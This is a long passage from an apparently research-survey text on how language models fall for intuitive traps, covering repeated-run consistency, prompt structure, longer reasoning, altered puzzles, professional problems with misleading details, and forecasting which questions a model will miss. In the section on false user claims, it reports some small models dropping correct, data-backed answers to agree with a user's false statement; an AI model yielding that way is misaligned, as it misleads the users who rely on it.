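Consistency is not good in itself, because a model can give the same wrong answer every time. In Wunderlich's results for the car wash question, 38 models made the same choice in all ten runs. Five of them always said to drive, and 33 always said to walk. All 38 would score as perfectly consistent on a measure that only compared a model's answers with each other.

pass^k avoids this problem because it counts only correct answers, and so does Reliable@k. But neither distinguishes between kinds of failure. A model that gives the lure in all six runs and a model that gives six different wrong answers both have a pass^4 of zero. The lure share over repeated runs would tell them apart, but none of the studies in this section reports it.

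The distinction also affects whether asking again helps. In their earlier study, Faghih and colleagues had models paraphrase the question and use the answers to several versions, which recovered some of the correct answers the models had missed with the original wording. Taking the most common of several answers works if the model is usually right. If a model has a 70% chance of being right on each independent attempt, a majority of five will be right 84% of the time. But if that chance is 40% and every wrong answer is the lure, the majority will be right only 32% of the time, so voting makes the result worse.

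Disagreement between answers at least warns a user that something is wrong. On the car wash question, 33 models said to walk every time. Someone using one of them would have had no such warning, and could easily have taken ten identical answers as confirmation that walking was right.

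## Experiments that change how a model reasons

Claude Sonnet 4.5 was one of the 33 models that answered "walk" in all ten of Wunderlich's runs, but Heejin Jo, an independent researcher, got it to answer "drive" by changing the instructions that came before the question. Experiments like this keep the question the same and change how the model reasons.

### Stating the task first

Jo develops InterviewMate, a program that coaches people during job interviews. Its prompt includes STAR (situation, task, action, result), a common scheme for answering interview questions. In *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, Jo tested whether STAR helps with the car wash question, using a distance of 100 metres and running each of six prompts 20 times.

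| What came before the question | "Drive" in 20 runs |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 |
| A role (expert adviser) | 0 |
| Role and facts about the user | 6 |
| Role and STAR | 17 |
| Role, STAR and facts | 19 |
| Role, STAR, facts and further background | 20 |

The facts placed the user at home and her Honda Civic in the driveway, but the model still usually recommended walking. STAR added no facts but made the model write down the situation and the task before recommending an action. With STAR alone, the model described the task as mainly about the car, such as getting it to the car wash, in all 17 correct runs, and as about the person in the three wrong runs.

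Jo argues that once the model has written that the car must get to the car wash, "drive" is the natural continuation. The pattern fits this explanation but doesn't prove it, since a model that was already likely to answer "drive" might also be more likely to mention the car. Longer answers can't easily explain the improvement, because the model took almost as long to answer with only a role as with STAR (a median of 7.6 seconds against 7.9), and all of its role-only answers were wrong.

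After each wrong answer, Jo asked how the car would get washed if the user walked. The model then corrected 53 of the 54 wrong answers it had given without STAR, but only two of the four it had given with STAR. Jo suggests that a structured argument for walking is harder to abandon, but four cases are too few to tell.

In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, Jo gave the short STAR prompt to the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6, which answered correctly in all 100 runs. When Jo put the same STAR instructions inside InterviewMate's full prompt of more than 60 lines, the model answered correctly in 0 of 20 runs with one user profile and 6 of 20 with another.

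The full prompt also told the model to "lead with specifics" and to keep most answers to between 30 and 60 words. Jo thinks such instructions made the model answer before it reasoned. In a separate trial, it began with "Short answer: Walk", worked through STAR, noticed that the car had to be there, and ended by recommending driving. The main failures were different, because none of the 20 responses with the first profile mentioned that the car had to be there, even after giving the wrong answer. The full prompt also told the model to play a job candidate, and Jo didn't test the instructions separately, so another part of the prompt may have caused the errors.

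Both studies used one question and one company's models, and Jo was testing a prompt from Jo's own product. The second study's results were unfavourable to the product, though, and Jo withdrew the suggestion that the first study had validated the product's design. The second study didn't run Sonnet 4.6 without STAR, so it doesn't show how much STAR contributed to the 100 correct answers.

Neither study included the control question in which the errand is to get a gift card and walking is right, so STAR might just make the model favour driving. Li and colleagues found that such controls can change the conclusion. One of their prompts raised GPT-5.4's accuracy by 9 points on questions with an unstated requirement but didn't help on the paired questions. They tested three prompts on four models in this way, and only one of the twelve combinations showed an improvement.

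### Longer reasoning and distraction

In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) looked for tasks on which models do worse when they reason for longer. In one design, they asked the model for a set amount of reasoning. In the other, they let the model decide how long to reason, collected five answers to each question, and compared the shorter answers with the longer ones.

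In one task, researchers told the model that it had an apple and an orange, added up to five irrelevant statements about probability or pieces of Python code, and then asked how many fruits it had. The answer was always 2. With the probability statements, Claude Opus 4 was almost always right when it reasoned little or not at all, but its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% when it reasoned at length. With the code, its accuracy fell to about 80%. OpenAI's o3 was more stable, and with the code it became more accurate when the researchers asked for more reasoning.

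DeepSeek-R1's accuracy dropped the most. On questions with five probability statements, it was right in about 70% of its shortest answers and 30% of its longest. But the drop occurred only when the model chose how long to reason, and in that setting getting sidetracked may have caused both the longer answers and the errors. Claude Opus 4's decline is better evidence that longer reasoning can itself reduce accuracy, because it also occurred when the researchers set the amount of reasoning.

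Another task imitates famous paradoxes. In one question, a room contains enough people for a 50.7% chance that two share a birthday, and the model must say how many rooms there are. The answer is one. Models often recognised the birthday paradox and started the complicated mathematics it usually requires. Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek-R1 again did worse with more reasoning. Adding irrelevant statements tended to help, especially for o3, apparently because they made the paradox harder to recognise. Malek and colleagues' disguised puzzles had a similar effect.

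The models stayed accurate with longer reasoning on GSM8K, a standard arithmetic benchmark, and even on a version of it with irrelevant sentences added. A developer who tested only those benchmarks would not have seen that longer reasoning caused failures on the apple-and-orange question.

The researchers also asked models to predict students' grades from their habits. As Claude Opus 4 reasoned for longer, its predictions depended less on hours of study, which predicted grades best, and more on sleep and stress. Giving it other students' habits and grades to check its ideas against largely corrected this.

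*Lost in the Noise* (2026) applies the second design to four other benchmarks. Without distracting material, longer answers were less accurate on two of them and more accurate on the other two. With distracting material, longer answers were less accurate on all four, for every model tested. This supports the earlier finding, but again doesn't show whether length caused the errors.

### Overriding a stated condition

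Jang and colleagues compared models with and without a thinking mode on 80 well-known puzzles that they had altered to be trivial, including the one about the infertile rabbits. The table shows the share of correct answers for the four models that can run in either mode.

| Model | Without thinking | With thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 73% | 53% |
| Qwen3-32B | 68% | 37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 66% | 66% |
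| Qwen3-235B | 65% | 38% |

Three of the four models did much worse with thinking on. Qwen3-32B did worse even though it took account of the altered conditions early in its reasoning more often with thinking (96% of attempts) than without (84%). It often abandoned them later.

The 80 puzzles are variations on only ten ideas, so they provide less evidence than 80 unrelated puzzles would. Some had several possible answers, and the researchers added an instruction to find the simplest. A model may have lost marks for a valid but elaborate solution. Reasoning models generally did better than other models on Malek and colleagues' altered puzzles.

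Another experiment changed only how long Qwen3-32B could reason. When the model reached a limit, the researchers inserted a sentence saying that it had to answer now. They tested the model on problems from AIME, a contest for American high-school students, and on difficult problems from MATH-500, using both the original problems and versions with an altered condition.

| Limit on reasoning | AIME, original | AIME, altered | MATH-500, original | MATH-500, altered |
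|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low (2,000 tokens) | 28.7% | 51.5% | 68.0% | 42.0% |
| Medium | 50.0% | 39.7% | 76.5% | 36.0% |
| High | 57.4% | 36.0% | 81.0% | 34.0% |
| Usual length | 72.8% | 29.6% | 85.5% | 30.6% |

At every step, more reasoning went with higher accuracy on the original problems and lower accuracy on the altered ones. Many of the differences between neighbouring rows are within the margin of error, but the overall trend is clear. The altered problems may need less calculation, which would explain why a low limit didn't reduce accuracy on them, but not why accuracy fell as the limit rose. This model was least able to resist a familiar but wrong solution at the setting where it scored highest on the benchmark.

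Reminding the model to accept the problem as written worked better overall than cutting its reasoning short. Three versions of this reminder raised accuracy on the altered AIME problems from 30% to between 36% and 43%, and changed accuracy on the originals by no more than 3 percentage points.

### Reasoning about beliefs

Theory of mind is the ability to work out what others believe, want or intend. In a common test, someone puts an object in one container and leaves, and another person moves it to a second container. The first person should look where they left it, because they don't know it has moved. Small changes to the story can reverse the answer. For example, if the second container is transparent, the first person will see the object when they return.

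GPT-3 had failed when stories were changed in ways like these. In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) wrote 14 new stories of this kind and scored each answer 0, ½ or 1. Claude scored 10 with thinking and 7 without. In one story, Jake fills a shoebox with toys and labels it "nike shoes". Without thinking, Claude answered that Jake would believe the box contained shoes, then corrected itself when the researchers asked why. They conclude that reasoning makes models more reliable at finding solutions they were already capable of finding. A three-point difference for one model on 14 stories is only modest support for this.

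Claude failed four of the stories in both modes. In one, Adu leaves a flower on a chest, and while he is away Lin moves it onto a suitcase, where Adu would see it when he came back. With thinking on, Claude retold the story step by step, called it a classic false-belief task, and answered that Adu would look on the chest. The researchers suggest that models fail here because they can't picture the scene. But "on the chest" is also the correct answer to the familiar version, so Claude may have made the same kind of error as the models that gave the familiar answers to the altered puzzles.

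De Haan and colleagues also collected earlier results for OpenAI's o3-mini at three levels of effort. On stories where a character has a false belief, its accuracy rose from 62.5% at low effort to 90.5% at medium and 99.5% at high. On stories where the character's belief is true, it fell from 65.5% to 38.5% and then 28.5%, so the average stayed at about 64%. With more effort, the model answered more often that the character was mistaken, but it didn't get better at distinguishing false beliefs from true ones. A test containing only false beliefs would have shown a large improvement. OpenAI's o1 didn't follow this pattern. Its accuracy on true beliefs rose from 37% to 49% with more effort.

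Results are also mixed in *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026), which compares reasoning models with non-reasoning models from the same series on three theory-of-mind benchmarks. The reasoning models did clearly better on ToMBench, worse in every pairing on ToMATO, and worse in most pairings on HiToM.

### Restating a problem or elaborating a first reading

These results would be compatible if the effect of reasoning depended on what the model wrote. Reasoning would help when the model stated the goal and conditions and worked from them, which fits STAR's success. It could do harm when the model elaborated a mistaken first reading, which fits the birthday question and Jang and colleagues' altered puzzles. This would also explain why a long chain of steps can help Qwen3-32B with an original competition problem and hurt it with an altered one.

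There is fairly good evidence that elaboration does harm, at least in models from 2025. The evidence that restating a condition helps is weaker, because a model can state the condition and then fail to use it. Claude did this with the flower, and Qwen3-32B often did it with the altered puzzles. In the study by Wu and colleagues, models often mentioned that a task was impossible and then made the plan anyway. So a restatement probably has to include what follows from the condition, such as that the car must go or that the flower is in plain view, and the model then has to act on it.

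None of these studies varied the restatement alone. A researcher could start the model's reply with either "Task: get the car to the car wash" or "Task: get to the car wash" and let the model continue. If the explanation is right, the model should answer "drive" much more often after the first opening, even when it goes on to reason at length. The same test with the gift card would show whether such openings improve the model's judgement or merely make it favour driving.

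The effect of extra reasoning is less clear for newer models. Humanity's First Exam found that it helped with text tasks, but Kraishan found no reliable reduction in six decision biases.

### What a trap score belongs to

A score on intuitive traps measures a model at a particular effort setting with a particular prompt. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash were almost tied on the altered puzzles with thinking off, but 28 points apart with it on. Someone choosing between them would need to know which mode they would use.

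The altered competition problems make it even harder to compare trap scores with the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index uses each model's best results, but the setting that produces a model's best benchmark score can also produce its worst score on a trap. To find out whether capability predicts resistance to traps, researchers should measure both at the same setting, and preferably repeat the comparison at several settings.

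The prompt can matter as much as the setting. Claude Sonnet 4.6 got the car wash question right every time with a 10-line prompt and never with one version of a 60-line prompt. A company that puts a model into a product therefore needs to test it with the product's full prompt and retest it whenever the prompt changes.

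## Traps placed in professional problems

A wrong answer about a car wash leads to a needless short walk, but a similar mistake in professional work could affect a price, an air-quality forecast or a planning decision. Three studies from 2026 put misleading details into problems from economics, atmospheric science and urban geography.

### An irrelevant passage in an economics problem

The red-herring experiment in *Wrong and More Confident* used 60 graduate microeconomics problems on topics such as monopoly, labour supply and bargaining. Each has one verified answer and a worked solution. The altered version of each problem adds a passage that looks relevant but isn't needed. The typical problem is 226 words long, and the typical red herring adds 37. The answer and the steps to it stay the same, so the original problem is a closely matched control.

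The 38 models included GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.5 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.7 Max. Each model answered both versions of every problem ten times, five of them with a request for a complete explanation. Accuracy fell from 58.7% to 46.4%, and the true fall is plausibly between 8 and 18 points. Every model did worse except Claude Sonnet 4, which did equally well on both versions, and the largest fall was 27 points.

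The table groups the models by how they reason at default settings. The last column shows the drop in accuracy as a fraction of the original accuracy.

| Models | Original problem | With red herring | Fall in points | Share of correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 that reason by default | 66.5% | 55.1% | 11.4 | 17% |
| 16 that can reason but don't by default | 54.9% | 42.1% | 12.8 | 23% |
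| 5 with no reasoning mode | 44.3% | 30.4% | 13.9 | 31% |

*Wrong and More Confident* concludes that reasoning ability gives no protection, because the drops in points didn't differ significantly between groups of models. But a model that solves fewer problems has fewer correct answers to lose. As a share of their correct answers, the models with no reasoning mode lost almost twice as much as those that reason by default. The study doesn't test whether that difference is larger than chance would produce. It also compares different models rather than the same model with reasoning on and off, so other differences between the groups may hide or exaggerate the effect of reasoning.

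Asking for an explanation raised accuracy by about six points, but the red herring did about as much harm with or without the request. A reviewer who only checked whether each answer followed from its explanation would have missed most of that harm. With the red herring added, the share of responses with correct reasoning fell from 57.9% to 45.9%, but the share whose final answer followed from the reasoning fell only from 85.9% to 84.6%.

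The "more confident" in the title refers to ratings of difficulty. In separate conversations, the models rated the difficulty of each problem from 1 to 10 without solving it. They rated the versions with a red herring 0.18 points easier on average, which is not statistically significant by the usual standard (p = 0.07). Thinking that a problem is easy is also different from being confident in a particular answer. The ratings give no sign that the models noticed any added difficulty, but they are only weak evidence that the red herring made the models more confident.

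The red herring lowered accuracy by 17.6 points on the quarter of problems that the models rated easiest and by 6.1 points on the quarter they rated hardest. Part of this difference arises because accuracy can't fall on a problem that a model always gets wrong. The models had never solved 42% of the hardest-rated problems in their original form, compared with 14% of the easiest-rated. Leaving out the problems a model never solved weakened the pattern.

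The study doesn't report which wrong answer each red herring suggests, so it is unclear how many of the errors were intuitive ones. Some models may have used an irrelevant number in their calculations, while others may have lost track of the problem, as some did when Gema and colleagues added irrelevant statements to the question about an apple and an orange. The study also didn't add neutral passages of the same length to the original problems, so the extra text itself may have caused some of the drop in scores.

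### A wrong answer predicted in advance

Ran, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science*, designed traps that reveal which mistake a model made. They started with 436 textbook problems in atmospheric science. The model answers each problem by writing a short program, which the researchers run to check whether the result is within 5% of the correct value. They altered one detail in 67 of the problems so that the usual method no longer worked. For each trap, they also wrote a program that applied the usual method anyway, and they stored its wrong answer.

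One trap involves two balls, each 4 cm across, on a frictionless surface at latitude 43° north. Their centres are 8 cm apart. Someone pushes them straight at each other at equal speeds, and the Earth's rotation makes their paths curve. The model has to find the speed at which they just miss.

The usual method assumes that the paths curve only slightly. Let v be the speed of each ball, S the distance between their centres and d their diameter. Each ball reaches the midpoint after a time S/2v. The rotation accelerates it sideways at a rate fv, where f is a constant that depends on latitude, so by then it has moved ½ × fv × (S/2v)² = fS²/8v to the side. The balls move to opposite sides, so they are fS²/4v apart. They just miss if this equals d, which gives

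v = fS²/4d

But these balls start only two diameters apart, and at such low speeds their paths curve too much for the approximation. Working out the exact paths gives

v = f(S² − d²)/4d

The correct speed is therefore about 3 micrometres per second, but the usual method gives 4. If the balls had started 100 diameters apart, the two formulas would have differed by only 0.01%.

The researchers tested five models, four of them both with and without reasoning, which made nine configurations. Each configuration attempted the problem three times. Only 5 of the 27 attempts were correct. Eighteen gave the wrong answer that the researchers had predicted, and these came from seven of the nine configurations. The same configurations could solve the original problem.

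A wrong number alone is weak evidence of what caused it. The model may have confused two units or dropped a term, and someone who studies the answer afterwards can often find an explanation that fits. To rule out such after-the-fact explanations, Ran and colleagues recorded the expected wrong answer in advance and counted a match only if every value was within 2% of it. If wrong answers were spread evenly, on a logarithmic scale, between a third of the correct value and three times that value, fewer than 2% would match by chance. On the balls problem, 18 of the 22 wrong answers matched. By contrast, the models had no common mistake on an unaltered problem about water vapour in a cloud, where the 36 wrong answers spanned more than forty orders of magnitude and no value other than zero appeared twice.

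The table shows the outcome of 27 attempts at each of five traps that the researchers describe in detail.

| What the usual method gets wrong | Correct | Predicted wrong answer | Other wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balls that start close together | 5 | 18 | 4 |
| Winds near the pole, where the Earth's curvature matters | 6 | 12 | 9 |
| An "eastward wind" instead of an "east wind" | 19 | 8 | 0 |
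| A speed measured in a frame that doesn't rotate with the Earth | 12 | 4 | 11 |
| A heat flow averaged over a layer of air, not measured at the ground | 18 | 6 | 3 |

In these five traps, 48 of the 75 wrong answers were the predicted ones, which is a lure share of 64%. The share across all 67 traps may be lower, because the researchers chose these five as illustrations.

A wrong answer that matches the prediction is better evidence for some traps than for others. An east wind blows from the east, while an eastward wind blows towards it, so changing the phrase turns a rise in temperature into a fall of the same size. All eight wrong answers matched the prediction, but any mistake about direction would have produced the same number. The polar problem asks for three values, and 12 attempts gave all three predicted values. A model is unlikely to arrive at that combination without treating the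 Earth as flat. In one of these attempts, the model included the latitude and the Earth's radius in its program but wrote that they were "not needed".

The researchers based some traps on problems where several strong models had already given the same wrong answer. For those traps, a match between the predicted and actual wrong answers confirms that the mistake is widespread, but it doesn't test a prediction made from the physics alone.

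Shared mistakes also make it risky to check one model's work against another's. On an unaltered problem about effective gravity, 27 of 48 attempts by 16 configurations gave the same wrong value, exactly half the correct one, so a majority vote would have chosen the wrong answer.

### Which configurations took the shortcut

The balls problem belongs to the hardest type of trap, in which an altered condition falls outside the regime, or range of conditions, where an approximation is valid. The configurations solved these traps in 42% of attempts, compared with 63% for traps that depend on a geometrical detail and 78% to 87% for the other four types.

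The next table ranks the configurations by accuracy on the full set of 436 problems. The last column shows the share of traps each configuration failed, counting only traps whose original problem it had solved.

| Configuration | Original problems | Traps | Failed after solving the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, reasoning | 98.0% | 96.0% | 3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, reasoning | 97.0% | 96.5% | 3% |
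| DeepSeek V4 Flash, reasoning | 90.5% | 87.1% | 6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 90.5% | 88.6% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6 27B, reasoning | 88.1% | 82.1% | 11% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 81.6% | 72.6% | 21% |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 83.1% | 73.1% | 21% |
| Qwen3.5 9B, reasoning | 85.1% | 64.7% | 29% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 66.7% | 57.2% | 36% |

The failure rate in the last column never falls from one row to the next, so a configuration's benchmark score predicted its performance on traps very well. This strongly supports the view that greater capability makes models more resistant to traps, but the benchmark covers the same field as the traps and includes the original versions of the trap problems. A score from a general index might predict performance on traps much less well.

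Reasoning reduced the failure rate for all four models that the researchers tested with and without it. With reasoning, though, Qwen3.5 9B's accuracy fell 20 points from the original problems to the trap versions, compared with 10 points without reasoning. The model solved many more of the original problems with reasoning, so there were more that it could then get wrong in the trap versions.

How the traps were built probably helped the strongest models. GPT-5.5 proposed 62 of the 67 traps, and the researchers kept a trap only if a leading model could solve it. Ran and colleagues therefore regard the 3% failure rate at the top of the capability range as a lower bound. This selection can't explain the whole relationship between capability and failure rate, because the relationship also appears among the Qwen models, which had no part in building the traps.

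Some of the failures may also have occurred because the problems were harder. When the researchers changed only the numbers, no configuration did significantly worse, so an unfamiliar version alone doesn't cause the errors. But finding the exact paths of the balls takes more work than using the approximation, and the researchers didn't test equally hard versions without a tempting shortcut.

### A false claim from the user

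In *Network-based Spatial Context Retrieval for Open-weight LLMs* (Perez, 2026), the user supplies a misleading detail that contradicts data the model already has. Each model received a summary, calculated from open map and population data, of the area within walking distance of a point in Chicago, Paris or Hanoi, along with an instruction not to contradict it. The model then answered two questions about the area and a third that contained a false claim.

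In Chicago, the summary listed 119 amenities but no supermarket or grocery store, but the user praised the supermarkets within an easy walk and asked whether the area would suit someone who cooks with fresh ingredients. In Paris, the user called a district with about 26,800 residents per square kilometre calm and low-density. In Hanoi, the user claimed that hardly anyone lived in a district with about 40,500.

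Each model answered the questions ten times for each of the three cities. Each run scored 1 if the model rejected the claim and cited the summary, 0.5 if it hedged or corrected the claim without citing the summary, and 0 if it accepted the claim. The maximum total was 30.

| Model family | Sizes tested (parameters) | Score out of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 | 12 billion | 22.5 to 23 |
| Qwen3 | 1.7 to 14 billion | 10 to 20.5 |
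| Llama 3.1 and 3.2 | 1 to 8 billion | 2 to 6.5 |
| Gemma 3 | 1 to 12 billion | 1 to 4 |

Model family mattered more than size. The smallest Qwen3 model scored 10 without its thinking mode, while the largest Gemma 3 model, with seven times as many parameters, scored 4. Gemma 4 scored almost six times as high as the Gemma 3 model of the same size. Age can't explain the gap between Gemma 3 and Qwen3, which came out a month apart in 2025, even if newer models do resist false claims better. The cause is probably a difference in how the companies trained them, which the study doesn't identify.

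Two models read the data correctly but gave up the right answer when the user contradicted them. Llama 3.1 8B stated in its first two answers that the summary listed no supermarket, then accepted the user's supermarkets in eight of ten runs. The largest Gemma 3 model also read the Chicago summary correctly, but in six runs it apologised for its earlier answer. These errors may have more to do with agreeing with users than with following a first thought.

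Thinking raised the smallest Qwen3 model's score from 10 to 14 and the 4-billion-parameter model's from 11.5 to 16.5, but lowered the 14-billion-parameter model's from 20.5 to 17.5. Most of that loss came from Hanoi, where the summary included a general warning that resident counts can be very low in commercial districts. Many models treated this warning as a fact about the district and used it to support the user's claim. Across all models, resistance was 65% of the maximum in Chicago, 43% in Paris and 14% in Hanoi.

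The scores come from only three false claims, each repeated ten times, so they don't show how a model would respond to others. The models are also small and ran in compressed form. Claude Fable 5.1 did the labelling for the full study, and in a trial comparison its labels agreed least with a person's on the question containing the false claim. The large gaps between families are unlikely to come from the labelling, but a difference of one or two points could.

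### Comparing the falls

The economics and atmospheric science results can be compared on one scale with those from the altered riddles, but the geography results can't, because Perez didn't ask the third question without its false claim.

| Test | Original | Altered | Fall in points | Share of correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economics, 38 models | 58.7% | 46.4% | 12 | 21% |
| Atmospheric science, nine configurations | 86.7% | 79.8% | 7 | 8% |
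| Riddles, nine models | 84.9% | 50.7% | 34 | 40% |

Scores fall much less on the professional problems than on the riddles, but the tests differ in too many ways to attribute this to the subject. The models answered the riddles without their thinking modes and could recite some of them. The economics problems were private, and their usual solution still worked after the change. The atmospheric science traps had to be solvable by a leading model.

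In economics, models with higher accuracy on the original problems lost as many points as the others (the correlation between original accuracy and the drop was 0.00). A high score therefore doesn't make a model immune to red herrings, but it can still be useful for ranking models. If one model scores 80% on the original problems and another 50%, and both lose 12 points, the stronger model is still 30 points ahead.

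The ranking is less reliable among models with similar scores. In the economics study, the strongest models' scores fell by 2 to 23 points when the problems were altered, so two models that both solved 80% of the original problems could solve 78% and 57% of the altered ones.

### How common such traps are

None of the three studies measures how often traps like these occur in ordinary work. If a fraction q of a user's problems contain a trap, then

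overall accuracy = (1 − q) × accuracy on ordinary problems + q × accuracy on traps

Going by the economics averages, red herrings would lower overall accuracy by 12 points if all of a user's problems contained one, by about 6 points if half did, and by about 0.1 points if 1% did.

Some types of trap are probably much more common in real work than others. Real reports and emails are full of irrelevant material, so red herrings may be common. Conditions that invalidate a standard method may be rare in routine calculations, but errors may do the most harm when those conditions occur. The studies didn't estimate the harm from any error.

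Some traps arise without anyone placing them. One of the unaltered textbook problems in Ran and colleagues' set is to calculate how far downwind people can smell a chemical from a chimney on a "totally overcast night". The air near the ground is often stable at night because the ground cools, but cloud prevents much of that cooling, so the correct calculation treats the air as neutral. DeepSeek V4 Pro treated it as stable because it was night. Experts could estimate how often such cases arise by looking for them in a random sample of calculations from ordinary work.

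## Predicting behaviour on a new question

A benchmark score gives the same forecast for every question. If a model scores 90% on a test, the best guess for any similar question is a 90% chance of a correct answer, whether it is a plain sum or a question whose intuitive answer is wrong. A user needs forecasts that differ between questions to decide which answers to check.

Researchers often grade such forecasts with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen question the model gets right received a higher forecast than a randomly chosen question it gets wrong, with ties counting as half. A perfect forecaster scores 1 and a random one 0.5. A benchmark average also scores 0.5, because it gives every question the same forecast.

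### How people forecast

Most people judge a model by a few of its answers. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) used an online survey to study how they do this. Each respondent estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, saw a model's answer to a different question, and could then change the estimate. The questions came from MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard, a set of tasks designed to be difficult for models. The survey produced 18,972 of these before-and-after comparisons and didn't name any model.

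For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing the answer to one didn't change people's expectations about the other. The researchers therefore trained BERT, a small language model, to find pairs where it would. On new pairs, BERT predicted whether people would change their minds, with an AUROC of 0.81, so people generalise in fairly consistent ways. By BERT's estimates, people are more likely to change their minds after a wrong answer (46%) than after a right one (32%). For example, people who see a model fail a basic question may also doubt it on a difficult one. This may help explain why sceptics draw such broad conclusions from the car wash question.

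These habits work well for judging people, since someone who can do calculus can nearly always add, but they work less well for models. In one pair of questions, the players in a football team swap positions several times. Respondents who saw a correct answer about Claire's final position became more confident that the model could also work out Alice's. Llama 2 70B got Claire's position right and Alice's wrong.

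A better model can therefore make more mistakes when people use it. Vafa and colleagues imagine two models that can do all arithmetic. The first can do nothing else, while the second can also do multivariable calculus but not the simpler single-variable calculus. A user who sees the second model solve a hard calculus problem may trust it with all of mathematics, including the single-variable problems it always gets wrong. The first model's user gives it only arithmetic and sees no errors, even though the second model is at least as good on every question.

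To look for this effect in real models, the researchers compared the answers of eight models with the confidence that BERT estimated people would have in them. They scored each case with

score = yb + α(1 − y)(1 − b)

where y is 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 if it doesn't, b is people's confidence that it will, and α is the weight on wrong answers. They then divided the average by its highest possible value. Setting α to 1 suits a user who relies on a model when at least 50% sure of it, and setting α to 99 suits one who has to be 99% sure. GPT-4 had the best score for the first user (0.569) and the worst for the second (0.379). Alpaca 7B, a much weaker model, had the worst score for the first user (0.466) and the best for the second (0.392).

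Vafa and colleagues conclude that large models can make people overconfident when mistakes have serious consequences, but the scores of 0.379 and 0.392 differ by only 0.013. When α is 99, the score is close to people's average doubt about the questions that a model got wrong. People would therefore have been a little over 60% confident in both models' wrong answers, so they were poor at anticipating either model's errors and hardly worse with GPT-4's. Making fewer errors also barely improves GPT-4's score.

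The survey didn't examine trap questions separately, but people are probably especially bad at predicting how models will answer them. These questions look easy, so someone who has seen a model solve hard problems has no reason to expect an error. The forecaster may also get the question wrong by giving the intuitive answer. In Frederick's research, people who answered 10 cents to the bat-and-ball problem thought it was easier than people who solved it did. Someone who believes the ball costs 10 cents will also take the same answer from a model as confirmation.

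Other early results were also discouraging. *PredictaBoard* (Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues, 2025) cites a public challenge by the researcher Nicholas Carlini, in which people did only slightly better than guessing when they forecast GPT-4's answers. It also cites a 2024 *Nature* study by Lexin Zhou and others, which found that a model's success on hard questions didn't guarantee success on easy ones in the same field, and that people's forecasts became less reliable as models became more capable.

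These findings concern models from 2024 or earlier. Errors on easy questions have since become rarer, and the best models miss few of the prompts in Humanity's First Exam on a single attempt. It is therefore safer to predict that a model will answer a new question correctly, but the lower error rate doesn't help identify which questions it will still miss.

### Forecasts from the text of a question

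A computer program, which Pacchiardi and colleagues call an assessor, can also make the forecast. It learns from a record of which questions a model got right and wrong, then estimates the chance of success on a new question before the model sees it. The researchers illustrate its value with a self-driving system that fails predictably at night. The driver knows to take over after dark, but wouldn't know when to take over from a system that fails less often and at random.

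PredictaBoard tests assessors on the answers of 41 models to MMLU-Pro. The researchers' own assessors converted the text of each question into numbers and fed them to a classifier. Four ways of producing the numbers and three kinds of classifier gave 12 combinations for each model, or 492 pairs of model and assessor. Most pairs did about as well as chance, and only a few had an AUROC near 0.7.

The researchers also calculated how many questions a user could let a model answer while keeping its error rate below a chosen limit. With a 20% limit, the best pairs could accept many questions, which isn't surprising because the best model was already 75% accurate. The number fell sharply with a 10% limit and was close to zero for every assessor with limits stricter than 5%. Results were worse on BIG-Bench Hard, which the assessors hadn't seen in training.

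### Rating what a question demands

These results may be poor partly because a question's wording is a bad guide to its difficulty. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) based their forecasts on ratings of what each question requires. They applied this method, ADeLe, to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks and to 15 models, from early GPT-3 models to OpenAI's o1. The figures here come from the 2025 preprint. The journal version appeared under the same title in April 2026.

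GPT-4o first rated every question on 18 scales, from 0 for no demand to 5 or above. Eleven scales cover abilities such as logical reasoning, five cover knowledge in different fields, and two cover how long the task takes and how unfamiliar it is. For example, a question about where Sally will look for a marble that Anne has moved might get a 4 for understanding other minds and a 0 for quantitative reasoning. GPT-4o also recorded how many answer choices each question had, since multiple-choice questions are easier to guess. Its ratings agreed well with the consensus ratings of five people on a sample of the questions.

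The researchers then drew a curve for each model on each scale, showing how its success rate falls as the demand rises. To isolate one demand, they used only questions on which no other demand had a higher rating. They defined the model's ability as the level at which the curve crosses 50%. Llama 3.1 405B had an ability of 4.3 in natural science, where level 4 means undergraduate knowledge and level 5 means graduate knowledge.

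Comparing a model's abilities with a question's demands gives a rough forecast and a reason for it. A model with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 will probably fail a question with demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0, because the second demand is well above the model's second ability. For the main forecasts, the researchers instead trained a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. It estimated the model's chance of success from each question's 19 ratings.

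The table shows its average AUROC across the 15 models, with stronger models given more weight. For comparison, the table also gives results for a Llama model trained on the full text of the questions and a simpler assessor that used only the average meaning of their words.

| Questions to forecast | Rated demands | Llama on full text | Average word meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| From tasks seen in training | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
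| From new tasks | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| From new benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.48 |

The ratings predicted no better than the full text on familiar tasks but held up better on unfamiliar ones. On new benchmarks, the forecast had an AUROC of 0.75, meaning that it ranked a right answer above a wrong one three times out of four. The AUROC was lower for o1 (0.71) than for GPT-4o (0.83), and it also fell more for the other reasoning models than for most models. Zhou and colleagues suggest that too few of their questions were hard enough to challenge the best models. If so, forecasting how today's models perform would require harder questions.

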